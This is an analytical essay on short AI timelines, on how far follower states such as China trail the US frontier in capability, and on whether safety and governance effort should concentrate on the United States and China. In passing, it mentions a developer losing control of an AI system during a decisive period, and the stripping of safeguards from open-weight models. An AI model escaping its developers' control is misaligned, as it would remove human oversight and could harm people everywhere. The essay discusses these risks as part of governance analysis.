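# Short AI timelines, the lag of trailing states, and the case for concentrating safety effort on the United States and China

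## The argument and the terms it uses

AI safety governance is the attempt to reduce the danger of catastrophe from advanced AI through laws, institutions, treaties and company rules. Technical safety research works on the AI systems themselves. Few people work on governance. In early 2022, *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance*, a post on the effective altruism movement's forum, estimated that about five people from the movement were working on EU AI governance. Members of the movement try to work out where money and careers do the most good. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that equals people across most mental work. Anyone with limited staff or money to contribute has to choose where to work as well as which topic to work on.

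People who live outside the United States and China feel the choice most. *Two ways non-U.S. folks can contribute to AI going well* describes several years of calls from such people, who point out that the leading laboratories are in the US and China, apart from Google's DeepMind in Britain, and ask, "what are the rest of us to do?" In *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers*, a Canadian describes finding only one path, which was to win a highly competitive job at an American organisation.

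Some people who expect powerful AI soon think scarce safety effort should be concentrated on the United States and China. Their argument has five premises.

1. Transformative AI probably arrives soon.
2. When it does, other states will still be some months or years behind.
3. The most lasting outcomes take shape in a decisive period shorter than that lag.
4. The actors who shape those outcomes are under US or Chinese jurisdiction.
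5. Scarce effort does most good where it reaches those actors.

So people with scarce effort to give should concentrate it there.

Premises 2 and 3 only work as a pair, because whether a lag excludes a state depends on how long the decisive period lasts. A state that trails the leader by nine months would miss a six-month period entirely. If the period lasted two years, the state would have its own transformative AI for the last fifteen months and could take part, so its government would be worth talking to.

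China complicates this argument. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimates that American systems lead the best Chinese ones by at least several months. That makes China both a frontier state and a follower. If the decisive period lasted three months, China would be shut out along with everyone else, and the argument would favour the United States alone. The lag supports concentrating on both countries only if the decisive period outlasts China's lag and ends before anyone else catches up. That range is narrow, since *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts European companies only 6 to 12 months behind the frontier.

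Competitive pressure is a different reason to put China on the list from the one in premise 3, and probably a better one. Anthropic expects that Chinese developers close behind would push American developers to release models faster and test them less. This effect requires only that the American developers feel the pressure, so it applies even if the decisive period is very short.

A short timeline matters to the argument in two ways. Trailing countries have less time to catch up before transformative AI exists, and slow instruments such as legislation have less time to take effect. If the technology were twenty years away, today's ranking of countries would be weak evidence of their ranking when it arrived.

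### Terms

*Transformative AI* means AI that changes the economy or the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters usually predict something narrower, such as AGI, which Negele and colleagues define as AI that matches or exceeds humans "at most economically useful cognitive work". This definition describes what a system can do rather than its effect on the world. AGI and transformative AI could arrive a year or more apart, so a forecast for AGI is not automatically a forecast for transformative AI.

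A *timeline* is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will exist, and it is best given as a probability distribution. For example, someone might think there is a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by the end of 2028 and a 50 per cent chance by 2036. Quoting only "2036" would leave out the 10 per cent chance by 2028, which may be what the decision should be based on.

Two measures of capability recur in the argument. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For example, a model with a 50 per cent time horizon of four hours succeeds on half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The four hours indicate how difficult the tasks are, and the model may finish them in minutes.

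The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, is a single capability score for each model, which the research organisation Epoch AI fits to results on many benchmarks. The method comes from educational testing. Each benchmark has a difficulty $d$, the capability at which a model would score 50 per cent, and a slope $a$, which measures how sharply scores rise around that point. For a model of capability $C$,

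$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-d)}}$$

With a slope of 0.1, a model ten points above a benchmark's difficulty should score about 73 per cent. The fitting procedure finds the values of $C$, $d$ and $a$ that best fit all the observed scores together, so two models can be placed on the same scale even if they weren't tested on all the same benchmarks. scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that on Anthropic's own version of the index, GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, has a difficulty slightly below 130. Claude 3 Opus, an older model with a capability close to that, scored 50.4 per cent.

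A *frontier state* is one whose jurisdiction contains developers of the most capable models. In this argument, the frontier states are the United States and China. A *follower* is a developer or state whose best own model is less capable than the leader's, and the *follower lag* is the time by which it trails. scaling01, a pseudonymous analyst, distinguishes two ways to measure this lag. The *backward-looking gap* is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. The *forward-looking gap* is how long the follower will need to reach the capability that the leader has now. Suppose the leader is six points ahead on the ECI and gains 15 points a year, while the follower gains 12. The leader passed the follower's present level 6/15 of a year ago, or about five months, and the follower will need 6/12 of a year, or six months, to reach the leader's present level. The backward-looking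 gap can be measured today, but the argument depends on how long followers will need to catch up once the leader has transformative AI, which can only be forecast.

*Access lag* is the time until a state can use a given capability by any route, including a model built elsewhere. A Portuguese hospital that subscribes to an American model on its release day has an access lag of zero, even if Portuguese developers are far behind. An *open-weight model* provides access that is harder to revoke, because anyone with the hardware can download its trained parameters and run it. One example is Kimi-K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, so running it takes a lot of hardware, but a government that holds a copy can keep using it whatever Moonshot or Beijing later decides.

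*Training compute* is the number of calculations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six calculations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations. Anthropic and many others also use "compute" for the chips themselves. *Catch-up algorithmic progress* is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that already exists. If better methods cut the requirement to a third, a follower could match that model a year later with 2 × 10²⁴ calculations. *Distillation* is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. For example, a follower might collect a million worked solutions from an American model and train its own to reproduce them. scaling01 would also count using the stronger model to grade the weaker one's answers as distillation.

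The *decisive period* is the time after transformative AI first exists when its most lasting consequences are settled. It is different from a *decisive strategic advantage*, which is a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals combined. Such an advantage is one way a short period could have permanent effects. Another is a developer losing control of a system, which could happen in the leading country without giving that country an advantage over anyone.

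### Who makes the argument

People seldom write out the whole argument. Its parts appear in texts about other questions, and the writers often stop before the conclusion or dispute one of the premises.

The 2022 forum post on the European Union comes closest to this argument. It lists arguments for and against the EU's relevance. One argument against is that the EU "is not an AI superpower", since it had only 10 of 74 identified AGI projects, and those were far from the best funded. Another is that EU legislation will not change the outcome enough to make influencing that legislation worthwhile. The author calls this argument particularly strong if AGI is less than about five years away, because the law would not have had time to change industry and research. The same entry also covers timelines beyond forty years, when the law's early influence would have faded. A further argument is about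 military routes to AGI, where the EU has no equivalent of the American defence research agencies.

Together these come close to premises 1, 2, 4 and 5, but premise 3 is missing. In the post, time is short because lawmaking is slow before AGI arrives, and there is no claim about a short period afterwards. The author had also tried to strengthen arguments that they did not share, and on balance believed the EU was relevant. *Will the EU regulations on AI matter to the rest of the world?* presents a blunter version of the case, again for discussion, in which EU rules do not affect the outcome and any work on them is therefore wasted.

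scaling01 gives the plainest statement of why a comparison would cover just two countries. The best models come from the United States and China, most AI research happens there, and most of the computing power is there. Europe has the money and the talent, scaling01 grants, but has shown no "meaningful interest in competing seriously". The article also contains a version of premise 1. Time horizons in software engineering double about every four months, and two or three more years of that would give AI that does work taking people months to years. The arithmetic holds up if the trend does: a horizon of two working days, doubled six times in two years, becomes 128 working days, and after three years it is about four years of work. scaling01 cares about the gap because it "changes who controls the future". But the article is an attempt to measure the gap, and it contains no advice on where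 safety staff should go.

The usual reference for premise 3 is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. He opens *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), with the claim that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, summarises the manuscript as arguing that AGI could come as soon as 2027, and that whichever of the United States and China reaches superintelligence first would determine global hegemony. AI Law Wiki's summary, *Situational Awareness*, attributes to him the view that a lead of even months could be overwhelming. This is the strongest form of premise 3, and it assumes that the leading country would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

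A milder argument for a similar conclusion relies on the pace of research and does not depend on conquest. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* warns that AI systems doing AI research could compress years of expected progress into months and leave rules obsolete within months of taking effect. This supports only part of the premise, because outdated rules can be replaced, and lasting outcomes are by definition hard to change.

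Anthropic accepts most of the other premises but is wary of the premise that everything lasting is settled before the followers arrive. It expects transformative AI by 2028 and describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-resourced, highly talented laboratories pursuing frontier AI. It wants the US and its allies to have a lead of 12 to 24 months, and thinks the time to secure one is limited. But it objects to the word "race", which can give "the false impression that there is a finish line", and expects a continuing contest. A company can consider a lead enormously valuable without accepting that premise. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in policies that hold back its Chinese competitors. Its recommendations are about keeping the American lead, mainly through tighter export controls on chips, and don't address how safety organisations should divide their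 staff.

Premises 4 and 5 have the widest support, including from writers who say little about short timelines. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, judges China and the US "far ahead of the rest of the world" in AI development and finds that the companies shaping frontier AI are overwhelmingly concentrated there. Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (2026), expects "two great powers alone" to develop advanced AI. He calls it untenable to think that middle powers, the wealthy or influential states outside those two, can substantially influence how the US and China develop it. He thinks the US government would resist and has the economic weight to resist successfully.

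Career advice comes closest to acting on the conclusion. *The US AI policy landscape* (2025), by the high-impact careers organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that the US government "may be the single most important actor" in shaping AI. It advises readers who expect the key decisions within three to five years to focus on AI earlier, and says they might choose a short master's degree instead of a doctorate, or a fellowship that gets them into government quickly. *China-related AI safety and governance*, also by 80,000 Hours, rates work in that field among the most promising China-related careers. Neither guide bases its advice on comparing trailing states' lag with a decisive period.

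### Two stronger claims

The conclusion is only that the next person or grant does the most good in the United States or China. People who hear the argument, and some who make it, wrongly infer that other states do not matter. A funder could accept the conclusion, send four-fifths of the budget to Washington and Beijing, and still think the remaining fifth well spent in Brussels or Seoul.

Leicht is a good example because he is blunt about the limits of middle powers' influence and still wants safety advocates to work in those countries. He would have advocates help them defend against misuse, protect their economies and keep the international order stable. He also thinks middle powers should band together to build frontier models. Reed, who interviewed him, puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years for a group of allied democracies. If they did this, premise 2 would fail for the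 group's members. *Two ways non-U.S. folks can contribute to AI going well* concedes that Brazil cannot regulate the American AI industry, but describes a wargame in which the team playing the EU, ignored for most of the session, proposed a treaty to halt the race to superintelligence and got the American and Chinese teams to sign. One wargame is weak evidence, as *Two ways* says, but it shows one way a state without frontier developers could suddenly become influential at a late stage.

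States behind the frontier can still cause harm, and the argument would also overreach if it assumed otherwise. Follower lag measures what a state can build, but misuse depends on which models people there can obtain. Anthropic notes that once developers publish a model's weights, users can remove its safeguards, and any state or non-state actor can then use it maliciously. Leicht adds two dangers that don't require an advanced model. Uneven access to new military technology could set off dormant conflicts, and countries with a strong position in the semiconductor supply chain might use it to halt AI development if they felt threatened enough. The Dutch company ASML, for example, has a near monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing chips.

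The same states can also be harmed by AI built elsewhere. Leicht told 80,000 Hours in an interview that countries that build no frontier models "capture all the risk" by default and few of the benefits. *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people* (2026), by someone who deploys AI in poorly resourced health services, makes a similar complaint about Africa, where frontier AI is arriving before the institutions to govern it. These points are consistent with premises 1 to 4, and they bear on premise 5 only if work on those harms does more good per person than work on the decisions made in Washington, Beijing and the laboratories.

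Premise 5 concerns effort that *reaches* the decisive actors, so it also doesn't require anyone to move. Some work done elsewhere can reach them. For example, a researcher in Ottawa can work out how to verify a limit on training runs, and officials in Washington can use the result. An EU rule that changed how American companies train their models would count too. Leicht argues against relying on such rules because the companies and the US government can now push back hard enough to weaken them. That is a judgement about present politics and could change if the politics do.

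## How soon transformative AI is expected, and what later dates change

Forecasts from 2026 for the arrival of very capable AI range from 2027 to the end of the century. The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave dates for the automation of coding. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave dates for the automation of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's own target.

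Surveys give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events). AI Impacts has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016 and published its fourth round in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarises the answers.

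These forecasters are predicting different events, and some don't define the event they are predicting. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the investor Nathan Benaich ends his *State of AI Report 2026* by predicting "AGI 2027" without defining AGI.

| Milestone | What it requires | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 (as of April 2026) | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
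| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Automated AI researcher | Advances deep learning and alignment research under human supervision | Company target: March 2028 | OpenAI |
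| AGI | Beats top-10% professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost | Medians: 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute; definition from Lee |
| High-level machine intelligence | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median: 2042 | Portfolio |
| Automation of all occupations | Machines could take over every job | Median: 2098 | Portfolio |

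### The November forecasts

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported only slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Less than three months later, it moved its dates much earlier, with Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher going from about 2030 to 2027.

The main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth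 in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it to help from AI.

To get a number for their model, Lifland and colleagues used METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. That share of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a figure that high by November below 4 per cent. Their simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028 for the superhuman AI researcher. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027.

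The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them start from Anthropic's measurements or its employees' estimates of their own productivity. Those employees say they are around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while measured progress had not quite doubled. Outsiders can't check much of the remaining evidence. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

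OpenAI's data suggest a smaller effect. The company published a second instalment, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in November. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI measures its progress since August 2025 at 16.4 index points a year, against Epoch's estimate of 14 for the field since late 2024. That is 17 per cent faster, compared with 90 per cent at Anthropic. The baselines differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

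AI also does better on benchmarks than in ordinary work. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that by April the best model had an 80 per cent time horizon of three hours on METR's benchmark. Inside OpenAI, agents working alone complete 46 per cent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmarks favour well-defined tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, and that forecasts built on them overstate what AI can do in a laboratory. He adds that the discrepancy is growing. OpenAI's figure has still doubled from 23 per cent in March, and this may understate the agents' progress, since staff may hand over harder tasks as the agents improve.

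Other forecasters moved less than the AI Futures Project. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. According to Head Topics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言*, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of OpenAI's foundation, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three at the current pace. Inc. Russia reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his chance of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the usual view among people who fear extreme risks from AI as "a few years away, rather than a few months away".

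### Who has been right so far

Todd compared forecasts with actual AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and anyone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have forecast well. Most forecasters had expected AI to reach the three-hour time horizon at the end of 2026, eight months later than it did.

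The AI Futures Project, by contrast, predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress that year was about 65 per cent as fast as in their scenario, and they later revised this to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the scenario's rapid advance from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of over the course of 2027.

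This record is a limited reason to discount the survey medians for AGI. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Such effects are what make AI transformative, so that prediction counts in the cautious forecasters' favour. AI could still change the balance of power before it changes the economy, since an army or a spy agency can adopt a new tool without waiting for everyone else.

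Premise 1 is fairly safe if "soon" means a substantial chance within about five years. The claim that AI will probably take over AI research in 2027 is much less well supported, because it relies heavily on data from one company.

### How much of the spread comes from definitions

The AI Impacts survey has the clearest example of a definition moving a date. Its respondents gave 2042 as the median for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 for the automation of every occupation. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every job, so the two dates ought to be close. AI Impacts isn't sure why they differ by 56 years, but a gap that wide suggests that many respondents don't hold a settled view. The survey has other weaknesses as a guide to 2026. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, only 10 per cent of the people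 it invited responded, and researchers at the frontier companies are probably underrepresented.

The choice of threshold also changes the date within a single forecast. The AI Futures Project originally predicted when the automated coder would arrive by estimating when AI would reach a certain time horizon. In April Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years of work to one. With horizons doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, because a threefold difference is about 1.6 doublings. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead later called the method seriously weak, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

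Definitions don't explain the largest disagreement. Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as demanding as the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI, yet the AI Futures Project gives it a 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028, while the institute's median expert says 2050. Part of the gap arises because the institute asks when most of its panellists will *agree* that AGI exists, which could be a while after it does. The 2050 median also assumes that this happens before 2100, which the median panellist thought 80 per cent likely, so someone who held both median views would put the chance by 2050 at about 40 per cent. The panel also answered before METR's November report. These details might account for a few years of the gap, and the rest is a disagreement about how AI will develop.

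The disagreement probably comes mainly from different views of what happens after AI can do AI research. Lifland and colleagues expect such systems to improve their successors quickly, so on their view the milestones in the table's first four rows fall within a year or two of each other, and it hardly matters which one a forecaster picks. Someone who doubts this rapid improvement can consistently expect an automated coder in 2028 and AGI in 2050.

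The laboratories' targets are harder to compare with forecasters' milestones. OpenAI's automated researcher would work under human supervision, so the company could meet its March 2028 target without reaching the AI Futures Project's milestone. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described this as AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction, but judges it unlikely to come true and too imprecise to score easily.

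### What an early date contributes

Suppose transformative AI first exists at time $T$, a follower needs $F$ more months to build its own, and the decisive period lasts $D$ months. The follower arrives at $T + F$ and the period ends at $T + D$, so the follower misses it whenever

$$T + F > T + D, \quad \text{that is,} \quad F > D.$$

The arrival date $T$ cancels out, so a country nine months behind misses a six-month decisive period whether that period comes in 2028 or 2048. Proof that transformative AI is coming in 2027 would therefore not, by itself, show who will be shut out.

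The date matters indirectly. $F$ is the lag when transformative AI arrives, but only today's lag can be measured, and the lag can change more over a longer wait. In a rough, invented example, a follower is nine months behind, the decisive period is six months, and random yearly changes in the lag have a standard deviation of four months. If transformative AI is a year away, the chance that the lag will still be longer than six months is about 77 per cent. If it is ten years away, the yearly changes accumulate to a standard deviation of almost 13 months, and the chance falls to 59 per cent. The longer timeline therefore weakens the case for ignoring this follower but does not eliminate it.

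An early date can also shorten a lag. Lifland and colleagues warn that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Better security takes time to build, so very short timelines could reduce $F$ for China to little more than the time needed to copy the files and find the chips to run them. That would count against premise 2, although it would also make China more relevant to the outcome.

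### What ten more years would change

A list of irrelevant countries drawn up for 2028 can't be relied on for 2038. Ten years is enough to replace most of the leading companies. OpenAI was a few weeks old at the start of 2016, Anthropic was founded in 2021, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were founded in 2023. Countries changed places much less over that period, and American companies led in 2016 and still do. Over longer periods countries move too. Japanese companies made about half of the world's semiconductors in the late 1980s and about a tenth thirty years later, while Taiwan went from having no contract chipmaker to having the most advanced one. The order among followers is less stable than the order at the top, because one well-funded company can lift a country several places.

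**Chip plants and power.** The Taiwanese company TSMC announced its first plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024, even though it already knew how to make the chips. A country that started from nothing in 2026 would have no advanced plant by 2028, and might have one by 2036. Nuclear power is slower still. France began building the reactor at Flamanville in 2007 and connected it to the grid in 2024. Data centres take only a year or two to build if the country can buy the chips and has a power supply available. Extra time therefore matters most to a state that wants an independent supply of chips. A rich ally of the United States that is content to import them could improve its position even on a fairly short timeline, and its main constraint is money.

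Later dates would give slow institutions time to act. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024, but most of its duties were due to apply later. A similar law proposed today would come too late if transformative AI arrived in 2028. With ten more years, regulators could hire staff, courts could settle what the law requires, and parliament could amend it. A student who begins university now could finish a doctorate and spend a year or two working in a ministry.

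Longer timelines also reduce the value of effort in Washington. Three presidential elections fall between now and the end of 2036. A policy adviser's contacts in the present administration are very useful if the important decisions come in 2027, but of little use if they come in 2036. Advocates of concentrating on the United States often compare fast access there with slow legislation elsewhere, but on a long timeline advisers have to rebuild that access several times.

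### Can a leader keep its lead for decades?

Someone who favours concentration can reply that the leader also benefits from ten more years. The leader earns the most money from AI and can spend it on more chips and researchers. Investors and engineers go where the best models are. Todd cites combined annualised revenue of $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026, which few followers could match with public money. Such leads can last in other industries. General Electric, Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce have dominated large jet engines for more than half a century, even though wealthy states have tried hard to break in.

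The reply holds if the leader improves faster than the follower. At the ECI rates used earlier, 15 points a year for the leader and 12 for the follower, a six-point gap grows to 36 points in ten years, and the forward-looking gap widens from six months to three years. In the earlier example with luck, a lead that grows by one month a year is enough to cancel the effect of the longer wait. The follower's chance of being more than six months behind is then about 84 per cent after one year and 85 per cent after ten.

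But the argument requires the leader to stay ahead by more than the length of the decisive period. A leader could hold first place for thirty years while its lead shrank from nine months to three. If the decisive period were six months, the followers would then catch up before it ended. Jet engines are also unusually hard to copy. Whether AI resembles them depends on how easily followers can reproduce the leader's work, and the reply assumes they can't do so easily.

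### The first nuclear tests

Nuclear weapons are the usual comparison for a technology that changes the balance of power, and their dates can be put into the same formula. The last two columns are for the two-stage thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb.

| State | First nuclear test | Years after the US | First two-stage thermonuclear test | Years after the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | – | November 1952 | – |
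| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4.1 | November 1955 | 3.1 |
| Britain | October 1952 | 7.2 | November 1957 | 5.0 |
| France | February 1960 | 14.6 | August 1968 | 15.8 |
| China | October 1964 | 19.3 | June 1967 | 14.6 |

The years before 1945 show why an early date matters to the ranking of states. A forecaster in 1939 would not have ranked them as the table does. German chemists had discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris was filing patents on chain reactions the following spring. In 1941 a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible and helped persuade the Americans to take the idea seriously. By 1945 the United States led alone, and France, after four years of occupation, was far behind. The order had changed within six years, though a world war is an extreme cause of such change.

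The order among the followers also changed after 1945. France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960, more than four years before China, but later that decade China tested a hydrogen bomb 14 months before France.

The table doesn't show whether these lags were too long, because that depends on $D$. All four followers would have been too late if everything important had been settled during the four-year American monopoly, but one lasting outcome came later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967. For that purpose the decisive period lasted about 21 and a half years, and China qualified with 26 months to spare. India first tested in 1974 and remains outside the category. The treaty grew out of a proposal that Ireland, which had no nuclear programme, began promoting at the United Nations in 1958.

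AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that weaken the comparison. A nuclear test either happens or doesn't, whereas AI capability is a matter of degree, and the leader may already be well past transformative AI when the follower reaches it. The hydrogen bomb offers a slight parallel, since the Americans had moved on to it within weeks of Britain's first fission test. Even a small nuclear arsenal acquired late can deter a much larger power, but it isn't clear that the third-best AI gives its owner anything similar.

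An AI model is also easier to copy than a nuclear weapon. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the American plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, whose first device closely followed it, but Soviet engineers still had to build a reactor and produce the plutonium. A thief who takes a model's weights has the finished product and needs only the hardware to run it. States can get AI legally as well, by subscribing to a model or downloading one. The nearest nuclear equivalent is the American bombs stationed in West Germany, which stayed under American control.

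Finally, AI systems already do some of the work of building their successors, which bombs cannot do, so the leader's advantage could grow after $T$ in a way that the American nuclear lead of 1945 could not.

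## How far China is behind the United States, and how the lag is measured

Estimates from 2026 of how far China trails the United States in AI include figures as different as 3 per cent and 11 months. The people making these estimates disagree about some facts, but they also measure different things and call them all "the gap".

The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, and the forward-looking gap is the time until the follower reaches the leader's present level. Newspapers often report the difference in scores on one day instead. For example, if an American model gets 83 on a test and a Chinese model gets 81, they report a gap of two points, which doesn't measure how far behind the Chinese model is in time. There is also a gap between the best unreleased models in each country. Outsiders can't measure it, but it could matter a great deal,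 because a company can use a model for its own research months before selling it.

### Kimi K3

Analysts applied several of these measures to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, for example, within days of its announcement on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that users see. It also came third in the world on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), because American companies had released newer models.

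scaling01 tried to turn the launch results into months. Epoch AI had not yet given Kimi K3 a score on its capabilities index, so scaling01 first estimated one from the Artificial Analysis ranking and got 158.3. Then Epoch's first test results came in. Kimi K3 did poorly on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model. Using the test results directly, scaling01 lowered the estimate to 155.5, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 153.9 to 158.2.

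That score falls between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. The backward-looking gap, counted from those dates to 16 July, is 4.4 to 5.3 months. scaling01 also fitted a trend line to each country's best models, and the lines are 6.1 months apart.

The range of 4.4 to 5.3 months is too narrow because it ignores the uncertainty in Kimi K3's score of 155.5. At the bottom of the score's confidence interval, Kimi K3 would be level with OpenAI's models of December 2025, judging by the scores Epoch AI published in May, and the gap would be seven months. At the top, it would be level with GPT-5.5, from late April, and the gap would be less than three months.

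scaling01 estimated the forward-looking gap by projecting when a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. Anthropic publishes scores only on its own version of the index, so scaling01 converted the model's score to about 161 on Epoch's scale. The trend line for Chinese models as a group reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after the launch. Moonshot's line reaches it on 23 December 2026, after 8.6 months, and the line for its Chinese rival Z.ai about a week later. Including uncertainty in the trends, the range is 6.6 to 14.4 months.

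The forward-looking gap is about twice the backward-looking one because American progress was unusually fast that spring. American companies went from Kimi K3's level to Mythos Preview's, a gain of about 5.5 points, in two months. Moonshot has been gaining 13.8 points a year, so it would need almost five months to gain as much. The backward-looking gap would be the same if Anthropic had never built Mythos Preview.

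### Why the argument needs the forward-looking gap

Premise 2 is about where other states will be when transformative AI arrives. The $F$ in the previous section's formula is the forward-looking gap on that day. The backward-looking gap on the same day would measure only how long ago the leader had a weaker system.

If both sides improve at the same steady rate, the two gaps are equal, and the backward-looking one can be used in place of the forward-looking one. This works less well when the leader speeds up. Epoch found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, whose weights the developers keep private. The average difference in score was 8 points. At 14 points a year, Epoch's estimate of the recent pace at the frontier, a follower needs almost seven months to gain 8 points. The four-month figure therefore probably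 understates how long open-weight developers will take to reach the level that closed models had in May.

This matters more if AI is starting to speed up AI research, as METR's work at Anthropic suggests. Suppose the leader doubles its pace to 28 points a year and the follower continues at 14. If the leader is 8 points ahead, the backward-looking gap is under three and a half months, but the forward-looking gap is still almost seven months. Someone watching only the backward-looking gap might think the follower was catching up when it was falling further behind every month.

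Forecasts of the forward-looking gap are fragile. scaling01's dates come from straight lines drawn through a few models, so one very good or very bad release from Moonshot would move them. Analysts can measure a forward-looking gap exactly only after the follower has closed it. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, which matched it on several tests, in January 2025. On those tests, the forward-looking gap in September 2024 was therefore a little over four months. Past cases like this are useful evidence, but they probably make followers look faster than they are, because they leave out everything followers have not yet matched.

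On scaling01's central estimates, China would not have a model as good as the leader's until after a six-month decisive period had ended, but would have one before the end of a twelve-month period. Using the backward-looking gap of about five months would wrongly suggest that China would have such a model within the six-month period.

### What the main measurements found

Epoch AI has the longest data series on the lag. Every model at the top of its index since 2023 has come from the United States, and it finds that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

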